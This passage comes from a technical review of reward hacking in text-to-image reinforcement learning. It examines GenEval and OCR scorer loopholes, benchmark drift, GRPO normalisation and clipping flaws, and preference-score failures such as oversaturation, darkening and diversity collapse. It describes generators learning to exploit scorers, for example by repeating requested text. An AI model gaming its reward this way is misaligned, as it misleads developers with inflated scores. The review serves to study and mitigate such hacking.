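The formula as printed penalises extra text heavily. A sign that shows "OPEN DAILY" twice instead of once needs eleven deletions, which brings the reward to zero. But a public copy of the Flow-GRPO scoring code, Pref-Restoration's *ocr.py*, joins all the text that PaddleOCR finds, ignores spaces and capitalisation, and gives a reward of 1 if the target appears anywhere in the result. The doubled sign therefore scores 1, as does a sign that reads "NEVER OPEN DAILY".

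In this code, extra text lowers the reward only when the exact target is missing. "OPEN DALY NOW" needs four edits to become "OPEN DAILY", which has nine characters without the space, so the reward is 0.56. "OPEN DALY" alone earns 0.89, slightly less than under the printed formula. Adding the missing "I" to "OPEN DALY NOW" would raise its reward to 1, even with "NOW" still there. Training with this code therefore favours images that repeat the requested words, because each copy is another chance of an exact match and failed copies don't lower the reward once one copy is correct.

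*Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026), from VeRL-Omni, a newer library for training generators, replaces the OCR model with a vision-language model but still gives the full score if the target appears anywhere in the transcription. By default, the model samples its transcription with some randomness, so the same image can earn different rewards on different readings.

### What neither reward measures

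Neither reward measures background, lighting, style, realism, or variety between images of the same prompt. GenEval ignores everything outside the detected objects, and its colour check masks that area out. OCR accuracy depends only on the characters, so the same sign gets the same score on a detailed street as on a blank wall.

Both metrics can miss structural artifacts, even in objects that the prompt names. GenEval counts a five-legged giraffe as one giraffe if the detector is confident enough, and a mangled hand holding a correctly spelt sign doesn't lower OCR accuracy. All of GenEval's prompts ask for "a photo", but no rule tests whether the image looks like one. GenEval favors photos over drawings only incidentally, because its detector has trouble with drawings.

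These omissions matter most when a generator is trained on the score. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that training on GenEval alone often left backgrounds bare even when the objects were right.

### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval's detector and colour classifier have stayed the same since 2023, while generators have changed considerably. Kamath and colleagues tested whether GenEval's results still agree with human judgment. They generated an image for each of the 553 prompts with each of eight generators, then repeated this with six of the generators using expanded, more detailed prompts. Three people judged whether each image matched the original prompt, which gave 23,226 annotations. The table shows the percentage of images that passed without prompt expansion.

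| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap grows from about two or three points for the oldest generators to 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. It also distorts the ranking, placing Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel even though people rank it first. Papers often claim progress based on a GenEval gain of two or three points, which is much smaller than the benchmark's error on recent models.

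How closely GenEval matched human judgment at first is less clear than the trend since. In the original study, annotators passed 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and 72% of IF-XL's, while GenEval passed 50% and 61%. Kamath and colleagues, however, found GenEval slightly too lenient with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The two studies used different images and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but GenEval may have been too strict with good generators from the beginning.

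GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's images and people failed only 6.9%, so people accepted at least 72% of the images that GenEval failed. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gives at least 24%. A weaker generator still makes many real mistakes that the reward can help correct. As it improves, differences in reward depend more on whether the detector recognised a correct object, and training pushes the generator towards objects that the detector recognises easily.

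*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks a generated image against its prompt, then edits or regenerates it until the checks succeed, without retraining the generator. GenEval failed 227 of the system's images, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) did what the prompt asked. Those 190 included 75 of the 90 failures on prompts with two coloured objects, 35 of the 41 on counting, and all 16 on prompts that only named two objects. In some cases the detector had missed an object, such as a black teddy bear or a blue carrot. In another, GenEval had classified a green tennis racket as brown.

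Mun and colleagues point out that 83.7% is not the rate at which GenEval rejects correct images. The 190 disputed failures are about 9% of the 2,212 images that their percentages imply. The judge was another model, and it didn't look at the images that GenEval had passed. EPIC had already checked its images, so fewer of the failures were real mistakes than would be the case with an ordinary generator. Even so, the result agrees with the human study in direction and rough size.

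GenEval is also nearly saturated. When Kamath and colleagues used expanded prompts, people passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. These generators have mastered GenEval's short prompts, but following instructions in general is much harder. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131, and the best dedicated image generator met all the requirements in only 23.9% of the scored tasks.

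### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built a replacement for GenEval with 800 prompts. Each prompt contains three to ten "atoms" (single objects, attributes, counts or relations). Half of the 40 object types come from outside COCO, counts go up to seven, and relations include verbs such as "chasing". Human annotators found that the best generator got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

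The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. The model answers one question for each atom, and the score uses the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates how many atoms are right. The geometric mean,

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

estimates whether the whole prompt is right, because one low value pulls it down further. Suppose three atoms get 0.95 and a fourth gets 0.10. The arithmetic mean is 0.74 and the geometric mean 0.54. A person would simply fail the image, which helps explain why the geometric mean gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6% when people give it 31.0%.

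Soft-TIFA still ranks individual images well, scoring a random correct image above a random incorrect one about 94.5% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also tested judges released at three different dates. When a judge answered one question about the whole prompt, it agreed with people less often about images from generators newer than itself. Asking separate questions about parts of the prompt reduced this decline, but Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift as generators change.

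A higher GenEval 2 score doesn't guarantee an improvement that people notice on ordinary prompts. EPIC raised one generator's score from 34.2% to 71.5%. Mun and colleagues then asked volunteers to compare images from that generator with and without EPIC on DrawBench, a set of 200 more varied prompts. With ties counted as half, the volunteers favoured EPIC for prompt alignment 54.1% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference.

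GenEval 2 is already becoming a reward too. The training library UniRL includes it as a built-in scorer, alongside PickScore, HPS and OCR. Evaluating with a second judge can help reveal gains that depend on the first judge's mistakes. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results from both Qwen3-VL and an independent model, InternVL3.5. But both models answer the same questions about the same atoms, and none of those questions covers the background or how many legs a giraffe has.

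## How optimisation magnifies small scoring errors

An image can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Optimisation selects for both kinds of image, even when it consists only of picking the highest-scoring image from several.

### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an error, $s = q + e$, where quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 16 images scores on average $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.50$ points above the mean. Because quality and error are independent and have the same distribution, each contributes on average half of that, or 1.25 points.

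The chosen image is better than average, but only by half as much as its score suggests. A judge who could see true quality would have found an image 1.77 points better than average. Choosing from 64 images instead of 16 raises the expected lead in score to about 3.3 points, but half of that is still error. In this simple model, choosing from more images never makes the results worse.

The split changes when the images resemble each other. In general, the share of the lead that comes from error is

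$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.5 while $\sigma_e$ stays at 1, error accounts for 80% of the lead. The best of 16 then appears to be about 2 points better than average but is really only 0.4 points better. The images in a GRPO group are of this sort, and DanceGRPO even starts them all from the same noise.

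The effects of training accumulate, unlike those of selection. Scoring errors that follow a visible feature are bias. If a scorer overrates saturated colours, for example, every group pushes the generator towards more saturation. Errors with no consistent link to anything in the picture are noise. They favour one feature in one group and another in the next, so they largely cancel over thousands of groups. PickScore and HPS give the same image the same score every time, so their noise consists of errors too irregular for the generator to learn from, rather than randomness in the scorer.

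### Equal advantages from unequal gaps

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes tiny gaps in score count as much as large ones. Four images that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 get the same advantages.

If PickScore gives four images scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.03, its Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the highest-scoring image to the lowest only 50.7% of the time. If the scores are 22, 23, 24 and 25, the prediction is 95%. GRPO pushes the generator equally hard in both cases.

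Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trace the effect through the gradient. Let $\Delta r_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$ be an image's distance from the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ the group's standard deviation, so that $A_i = \Delta r_i / \sigma_r$. Without clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient of the GRPO objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} A_i \nabla_\theta \rho_{t,i}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \Delta r_i \nabla_\theta \rho_{t,i}\Big].$$

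Each group's contribution is therefore multiplied by $1/\sigma_r$, which is large when the scores are close together. Wang, Li and colleagues call the result an illusory advantage and conclude that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$.

That conclusion holds only if the distances $\Delta r_i$ stay the same. In a tight group they are small too, so the two effects cancel and the advantages are the same size as in any other group. This is a problem because groups that provide little useful information influence training as much as groups that provide a lot.

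*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits the variance of the scores into real differences and noise, $\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. The paper concerns text, but the algebra is the same for images. If two groups have the same noise variance, but the real variance is nine times that in the first and one ninth of it in the second, noise makes up 10% of the first group's score variance and 90% of the second's. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ makes the advantages in both groups equally large on average. Without the division, the noisy group's advantages are only a third as large as the other's.

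*RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies language models that act as agents, proves that the squared error of the estimated gradient for a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. If the noise stays the same, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples that bound. Sampling more outputs per prompt lowers it.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify mistakes in rule-based rewards, even though their scores aren't tightly clustered decimals. Suppose 23 of 24 images earn GenEval's full reward and the other earns 0.75. The lower-scoring image gets an advantage of −4.8, while each of the others gets +0.2. Its advantage would be the same if it had scored 0 or 0.99. With a strong generator, a single low score may well mean the detector missed a correct object, in which case the update strongly penalises a good image.

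The obvious remedy is to leave out the division. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, reports that this alone helps reduce hacking. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that, in language-model experiments, leaving it out improved quality and diversity when the reward was a Bradley–Terry score, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

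### Giving large gaps more weight

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, argue that omitting the division doesn't go far enough. They first show that the normalised advantage is a biased estimate of the true one. They sort possible rewards into bins, where bin $j$ has probability $p_j$, reward $r_j$, expected reward $\eta_j$ and typical standard deviation $\sigma_j$. For a large group of $G$ images, the expected normalised advantage is

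$$\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_j \frac{1}{\sigma_j + \epsilon}\; p_j\,(r_j - \eta_j).$$

The true advantage is the sum of the terms $p_j(r_j - \eta_j)$. Normalisation multiplies each term by $1/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, so the terms with the smallest spread grow most. Assuming a large group introduces little error. For normally distributed rewards, the estimated standard deviation is on average 3.5% too low with a group of 8 and 1.7% too low with a group of 16.

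The size of the problem depends on how small $\sigma_j$ is in practice. Sun and colleagues give examples in which CLIP and HPS v2.1 assign nearly equal scores to different images for the same prompt, but these examples do not show how often this happens.

If training simply omits the division, the push on each image is proportional to $\Delta r$. Small differences, which are more likely to be noise, still have some influence. Super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS) therefore replaces the advantage with

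$$\tilde A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, for example, an image three times as far from the mean gets nine times the push. An image in the group that scored 0.1 to 0.4 would get 10,000 times the push of its counterpart in the group that scored 0.280 to 0.283. Sun and colleagues keep the updates at a workable size by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Because the batch spans many prompts, this preserves the differences between groups.

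When FLUX.1-dev was trained on a mixture of HPS v2.1 and CLIP, ordinary DanceGRPO lowered its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while SLAS gave a score of 0.67. On the long prompts of UniGenBench++, a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judges how well images follow their prompts, DanceGRPO lowered the base model's score from 69.2 to 65.7, and SLAS lowered it only to 68.3.

Sun and colleagues suggest that their training prompts were too short to prepare the model for long ones. That can't explain the losses on short prompts, where the style score fell from 86.2 to 82.3 with SLAS and to 76.3 with DanceGRPO, and the score for written text fell from 37.6 to 28.2 with both. SLAS's change to the advantages reduced the damage to style but not to written text.

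SLAS also has a weakness because its formula treats large score gaps as more trustworthy than small ones. That is sensible when scoring errors are random noise, but a strong bias can also produce large gaps. If the scorer greatly overrates an oversaturated image, SLAS gives that image even more weight.

### When clipping does not restrain the update

GRPO uses clipping to limit large updates. Clipping takes effect when the probability ratio $\rho$ rises above $1 + \varepsilon$ for an image with a positive advantage, or falls below $1 - \varepsilon$ for one with a negative advantage. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that the upper limit hardly ever takes effect in flow-matching models.

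The reason lies in how the sampler chooses each step. The old model predicts a mean for the next state and adds noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $s_t$. If training has since shifted the predicted mean by $\Delta\mu$, the log of the ratio is

$$\log \rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2 s_t^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon}{s_t}.$$

The second term averages to zero over the noise, but the first is always negative. The old model sampled its step around the old mean, so shifting the mean in any direction usually makes that step slightly less probable. Most ratios therefore fall below 1. Images with positive advantages seldom reach the upper limit, and those with negative advantages reach the lower limit more often.

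A negative average log ratio arises whenever two probability distributions differ, although Wang, Liang and colleagues present it as a difference between image generators and language models, which choose among separate tokens. Its dependence on $s_t$ is specific to these image generators. Because $s_t$ changes from one denoising step to the next, the size of the average changes too, and a single clipping range can't suit every step.

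In measurements of Flow-GRPO, no importance ratios exceeded $1 + \varepsilon$ at any denoising step, and ratios were clipped at the lower limit only at the last step. The gradient's size varied about twentyfold between steps and was largest where little noise remained, so a few steps could dominate training.

GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio by adding back the negative term and multiplying by $s_t$:

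$$\log \hat\rho_t = s_t\Big(\log \rho_t + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2 s_t^2}\Big) = -\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon.$$

The corrected log ratio is centred on zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on the noise level. GRPO-Guard also reweights the steps, which reduces the variation in gradient size to a factor of about 2.5.

Wang, Liang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev. Neither comparison used a KL penalty. Their proxy score was the training reward. Their "gold score" was the average of three scores not used in training (HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that grades images), each relative to the base model, so a gold score of 1 means no change.

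| Generator and training reward | Proxy score, base model | Proxy, ordinary GRPO | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, ordinary GRPO | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, OCR accuracy | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
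| FLUX.1-dev, OCR accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

When ordinary GRPO is used to train on GenEval or OCR accuracy, the proxy score rises quickly while the gold score falls. With GRPO-Guard, the proxy score rises almost as high and the gold score falls much less. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO-Guard prevents nearly all of the gold-score loss for OCR accuracy but only about a third of it for GenEval, where the gold score still ends 11% below the base model's.

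An ablation on OCR accuracy links the improvement to correcting the ratios. Recentring them alone considerably slowed the fall in the gold score, and evening out their spread slowed it further. The full method also uses a lower learning rate than the baseline, but it reaches similar proxy scores in the same number of steps, so slower learning is unlikely to explain much of the difference. According to the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, the benefit remained when both methods used a KL penalty.

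The gold score also misses some failures. It rose by 16% in the ordinary PickScore run, even though Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the run produced distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds. Three scores that resemble PickScore can share its errors, and none of them measures variety.

People also compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and OCR tasks, and clearly favoured GRPO-Guard over ordinary GRPO for image quality and overall. This supports the gold scores on those tasks, but both images in each pair came from tuned models, so it doesn't show whether GRPO-Guard's images were as good as the base model's.

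### Steep directions in the reward model

ReFL and DRaFT are also prone to reward hacking, although they use neither group normalisation nor probability ratios. They backpropagate the score through the image's pixels, and the resulting gradient shows which small change to the image would raise the score fastest. People may barely notice that change, or may dislike it. Researchers have long known that tiny pixel changes can completely alter an image classifier's answer, and Kim and Sim argue in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) that reward hacking works in the same way.

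They measure how sharply the reward drops around an image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| < d} r(x + \delta)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image of size less than $d$. In practice, the minimum is estimated by taking one step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. A large $S$ means the score depends on fine details that a slight change would destroy.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 with DRaFT and tracked sharpness ($S$) along with PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence of a causal link than their size suggests. Many things change together during training, so sharpness could rise while the other scores fell without either causing the other.

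A better test is to change the reward, as Kim and Sim did by replacing each image's score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it. Suppose one image scores 0.35 but drops to 0.25 after a slight change, while another scores 0.30 and drops only to 0.29. Under this flattened reward, the second image ranks higher instead of the first. Their full method, RSA-FT, also applies the idea to the generator's weights, using the gradient from nearby weights at which the reward is lower.

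The largest gain came with AlignProp, another method that uses the reward's gradient. The table shows the results on prompts from the HPS v2 benchmark.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary AlignProp raised HPS v2.1 but lowered PickScore. With RSA-FT, all three scores rose, including the one used for training. Steep directions therefore seem to limit scores as well as image quality. The gains were much smaller with ReFL, where PickScore rose from 21.96 to 22.13.

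Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 with and without RSA-FT. The RSA-FT versions won 57% to 65% of the comparisons for appearance and 57% to 68% for matching the prompt, though Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

Flattening removes only errors that a small change to the image can undo. If a scorer overrates saturated colours in general, it also overrates all the neighbours of a saturated image, because they are saturated too. The minimum score over the neighbourhood is then almost as inflated as the original score.

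### Prompts with different ceilings

The highest possible score can differ between a portrait and a plain white mug, even if both images are excellent. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that ignoring this difference leads to reward hacking. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of ICT scores, including the maximum, varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

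Many gradient-based methods minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

where each $R_k$ is a score, $w_k$ its weight and $C$ a constant target shared by all prompts. Suppose the target is 1.0, but acceptable images of the mug never score above 0.8. The loss continues to reward increases beyond 0.8, and by definition only unacceptable images can provide them.

The problem arises because this loss keeps pushing the score up, however high it already is. The shared constant $C$ isn't the cause, since it has no effect on the gradient, and setting it to 0.8 for the mug would lead to the same updates. A prompt-specific target makes a difference only if the gradient shrinks as the score approaches it, as it does when the loss is the squared distance to the target.

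Ba and colleagues tested simple versions of prompt-specific targets on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four scores. They measured the share of images that beat the base model's on all four scores and the share that did worse on all four. The shared-target mixture that did best on the first measure had 13.4% better and 2.6% worse. Using one combined target for each prompt gave 13.7% and 3.5%, while separate targets with a squared loss gave 10.8% and 6.7%.

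The full method reached 17.1% and 2.4%, and ten annotators preferred its images to the base model's 76% of the time. But it also uses GPT-4o to look for damaged images and remove the score responsible, and it changes how the remaining scores guide the generator, so the results don't show that the ceilings themselves matter much.

Ceilings may matter more in GRPO because it normalises scores within each group of images. Once every image in a group is near the best its prompt allows, the images differ little in real quality, but errors still make their scores differ slightly. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into full-sized advantages, so the model can keep updating on a prompt after there is little left to improve.

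### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues tried to remove the illusory advantage by comparing images in pairs. In Pref-GRPO, a vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at every pair of images in a group and chooses the better one. Each image's reward is then its win rate,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j),$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if image $i$ beats image $j$ and 0 otherwise.

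The Pref-GRPO paper tested the method with FLUX.1-dev on UniGenBench, the forerunner of UniGenBench++. The base model scored 61.30. Training on scores from UnifiedReward raised this to 63.62, and Pref-GRPO raised it to 69.46. The 5.84-point gap between the two trained models is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks, because the runs used different judges as well as different forms of reward.

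In a control experiment in the same paper, Wang, Li and colleagues separated the two changes by keeping the UnifiedReward scores but converting them into win rates, based on which image in each pair scored higher.

| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
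| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO (pairwise judge) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

With the same judge, win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench. The other 5.14 points came with the new judge, which is given both images at once. On GenEval, win rates accounted for 0.85 of the 3.25-point gain. Wang, Li and colleagues also report that win rates greatly reduced an unnatural darkening of the images. That benefit could easily be missing from the scores, because these benchmarks mainly measure how well an image follows its prompt.

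But Pref-GRPO still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so the benefit can't come from avoiding that division. For the scores 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that win rates have a wider spread than the raw scores, but normalisation removes that difference.

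Win rates do change the result when the gaps are uneven. If the top score were 0.300 instead of 0.283, ordinary GRPO would give that image an advantage of 1.73, while win rates would leave it at 1.34. Limiting the reward for unusually high scores may explain why the drift towards dark images slowed. SLAS does the opposite and gives large gaps extra weight, yet both methods reportedly led to less hacking than their baselines.

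*GARDO* criticises Pref-GRPO as computationally demanding and restricted to preference-based rewards. The measured increase in scoring time is modest for groups of eight, from 3 to 7 seconds per training step, but for groups of 16 it is from 5 to 22 seconds. The control experiment shows that win rates can be computed from any numerical score, though the gain on these benchmarks is small without a better judge.

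### How much is the optimiser's fault

Random scoring errors seem to do limited harm. When Wang, Li and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the pairwise judgements during training, Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, well above the 63.62 from training on UnifiedReward scores. Random reversals favour no particular kind of image, so they mostly cancel out. A judge that was wrong just as often, but always in favour of darker images, would train the generator to make darker images.

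The visible damage also depends on the score. In experiments by Ba and colleagues, each score produced its own kind of failure, which looked similar across several ways of combining and training on rewards. Training on HPS with direct gradients gave them oversaturated, harshly sharpened images, and Wang, Li and colleagues got severe oversaturation from HPS v2 with GRPO. Because the oversaturation also appears without GRPO's normalisation, normalisation can't be its source, and the most likely source is a bias in HPS.

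The optimiser controls how quickly and how far the generator moves toward the scorer's bias. Normalisation lets images with nearly equal scores keep driving training, and those updates go unchecked if clipping never takes effect. Correcting the optimiser can therefore allow many more useful training steps, but it doesn't change which images the scorer overrates. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't eliminate hacking that comes from flaws in the reward model.

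The optimiser is more to blame when the reward is GenEval or OCR accuracy. In the FLUX.1-dev runs, DanceGRPO covered images with horizontal and vertical stripes. Stripes do not affect either reward as long as the detector or text reader still works. GRPO-Guard trained on the same rewards to almost the same scores and produced clean images, so the stripes were a side effect of the training method.

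## What training on preference scores does to images

Unlike those stripes, other visible changes depend on which preference score the developers chose, and they grow as that score climbs.

### HPS v2: saturated colours and miscounted objects

Wang, Li and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2 with 5,000 machine-written prompts. The images were generated in groups of eight, and each group started from the same noise. The HPS v2 score kept rising, but around step 160 image quality collapsed and the colours became severely oversaturated. They also trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward with the same prompts.

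The table compares both tuned models with the base model. UniGenBench and T2I-CompBench test how well images match their prompts. The last three rows show held-out scores, which are computed separately for each image.

| FLUX.1-dev | Base model | Trained on HPS v2 | Trained on UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 | 63.62 |
| UniGenBench, style | 83.90 | 75.20 | 86.10 |
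| T2I-CompBench, 2D position | 28.01 | 22.06 | 28.91 |
| T2I-CompBench, 3D position | 40.04 | 33.75 | 40.04 |
| T2I-CompBench, counting | 61.88 | 56.34 | 62.47 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 62.66 | 66.13 | 67.44 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 |

Training on HPS v2 lowered scores in all ten UniGenBench categories. On T2I-CompBench, whose prompts combine several objects, attributes and relations, accuracy fell by about a fifth on 2D positions and nearly a sixth on 3D positions. Texture and shape scores improved, with shape rising from 48.32 to 51.55. This pattern fits Su and colleagues' finding that HPS v2 did no better than guessing when tested on the positions of objects, so it gives a generator little reward for getting them right.

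The evidence of a decline is stronger for counting than for position, because GenEval's counting score also fell, from 71.56 to 62.81, while its position score rose slightly, from 18.50 to 21.00. The colour results also differ between the two benchmarks, with a small improvement on T2I-CompBench and a decline on GenEval.

All three held-out scores in the table rose, but only slightly. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would be expected to choose the tuned model's image 55% of the time based on PickScore's gain of 0.20, and 52% of the time based on ImageReward's gain of 0.07. A developer who watched only these scores would still conclude that training had slightly improved the images. Besides oversaturating images, training on preference scores can distort objects, as Hong, Kao and colleagues found after training another generator, Janus-Pro, on HPS.

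### UnifiedReward: better answers in darker pictures

The UnifiedReward run is harder to judge. All ten UniGenBench categories improved, as did GenEval and every held-out score in the table. The model got better at including what prompts asked for, but as training went on its images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style that made them less pleasant to look at.

None of these figures reflects the darkening. The prompt-following tests check whether particular objects, actions or words are present, and a dim image can pass them all. UniGenBench's style category covers an image's look only by checking for the requested style, so a dark watercolour still counts as a watercolour.

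Wang, Li and colleagues found the drift toward darker images by looking at samples, and they do not report how much darker the average image became. Average brightness would be easy to compute before and after training, but someone has to suspect a change before measuring it.

### PickScore: the same picture from every seed

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore twice, once with a KL penalty and once without. The first row of the table gives the average PickScore on the test prompts. The other rows give held-out scores computed on DrawBench, including DeQA, a model that detects distortions, damaged textures and similar flaws.

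| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | PickScore, no KL penalty | PickScore, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, PickScore rose by 1.69 points. When two images for the same prompt differ by that much, people are predicted to choose the higher-scoring one about 84% of the time. All four held-out scores also rose, but the model's outputs converged on a single style (diversity collapse). The run with the penalty reached almost the same PickScore, and its outputs stayed varied.

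Three of the four held-out scores are slightly higher for the model that kept its variety, and the aesthetic predictor is higher for the collapsed one. These differences wouldn't alert anyone to the collapse, because both models beat the base model in every row. Liu and colleagues suggest that image quality held up without the penalty because PickScore overlaps with the scores they used to check quality. That overlap may explain why those scores rose, but they would have failed to detect the collapse even without it.

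The reason lies in how an average score is computed. For $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ made from prompt $c$, it is

$$\bar r(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, c).$$

Each term in the training objective depends on a single image, so the objective doesn't measure how much the images differ from one another. Suppose four seeds produce four different pictures of a woman on a horse, which score 23.2, 23.4, 23.6 and 23.8, for an average of 23.5. If the model then produces the last picture for every seed, the average rises to 23.8, even though the user has lost the other three pictures. Adding more scores of this kind doesn't help, because they also rate each image separately.

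Measuring variety requires comparing images in pairs, for example with

$$D(c) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j),$$

where $d$ measures how different two images look. If every seed gives the same picture, $D$ is zero, however good the picture is. One common choice for $d$ is LPIPS, which compares images through the internal signals of a neural network. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, include LPIPS among a dozen checks on models that they trained to please an aesthetic predictor. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the collapse with sample images instead, which establishes that it happened but not how strongly it affected the average prompt.

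The variety measure $D$ has to be read alongside the quality scores, because a model that produced random noise would also get a high $D$.

### How strong the case against ImageReward is

There is less measured evidence about ImageReward as a training reward. The clearest case is still an early experiment with four prompts, in which a held-out aesthetic score began to fall for only one of them. This decline shows that something went wrong, but doesn't identify a feature that ImageReward overrates the way HPS v2 overrates saturated colour.

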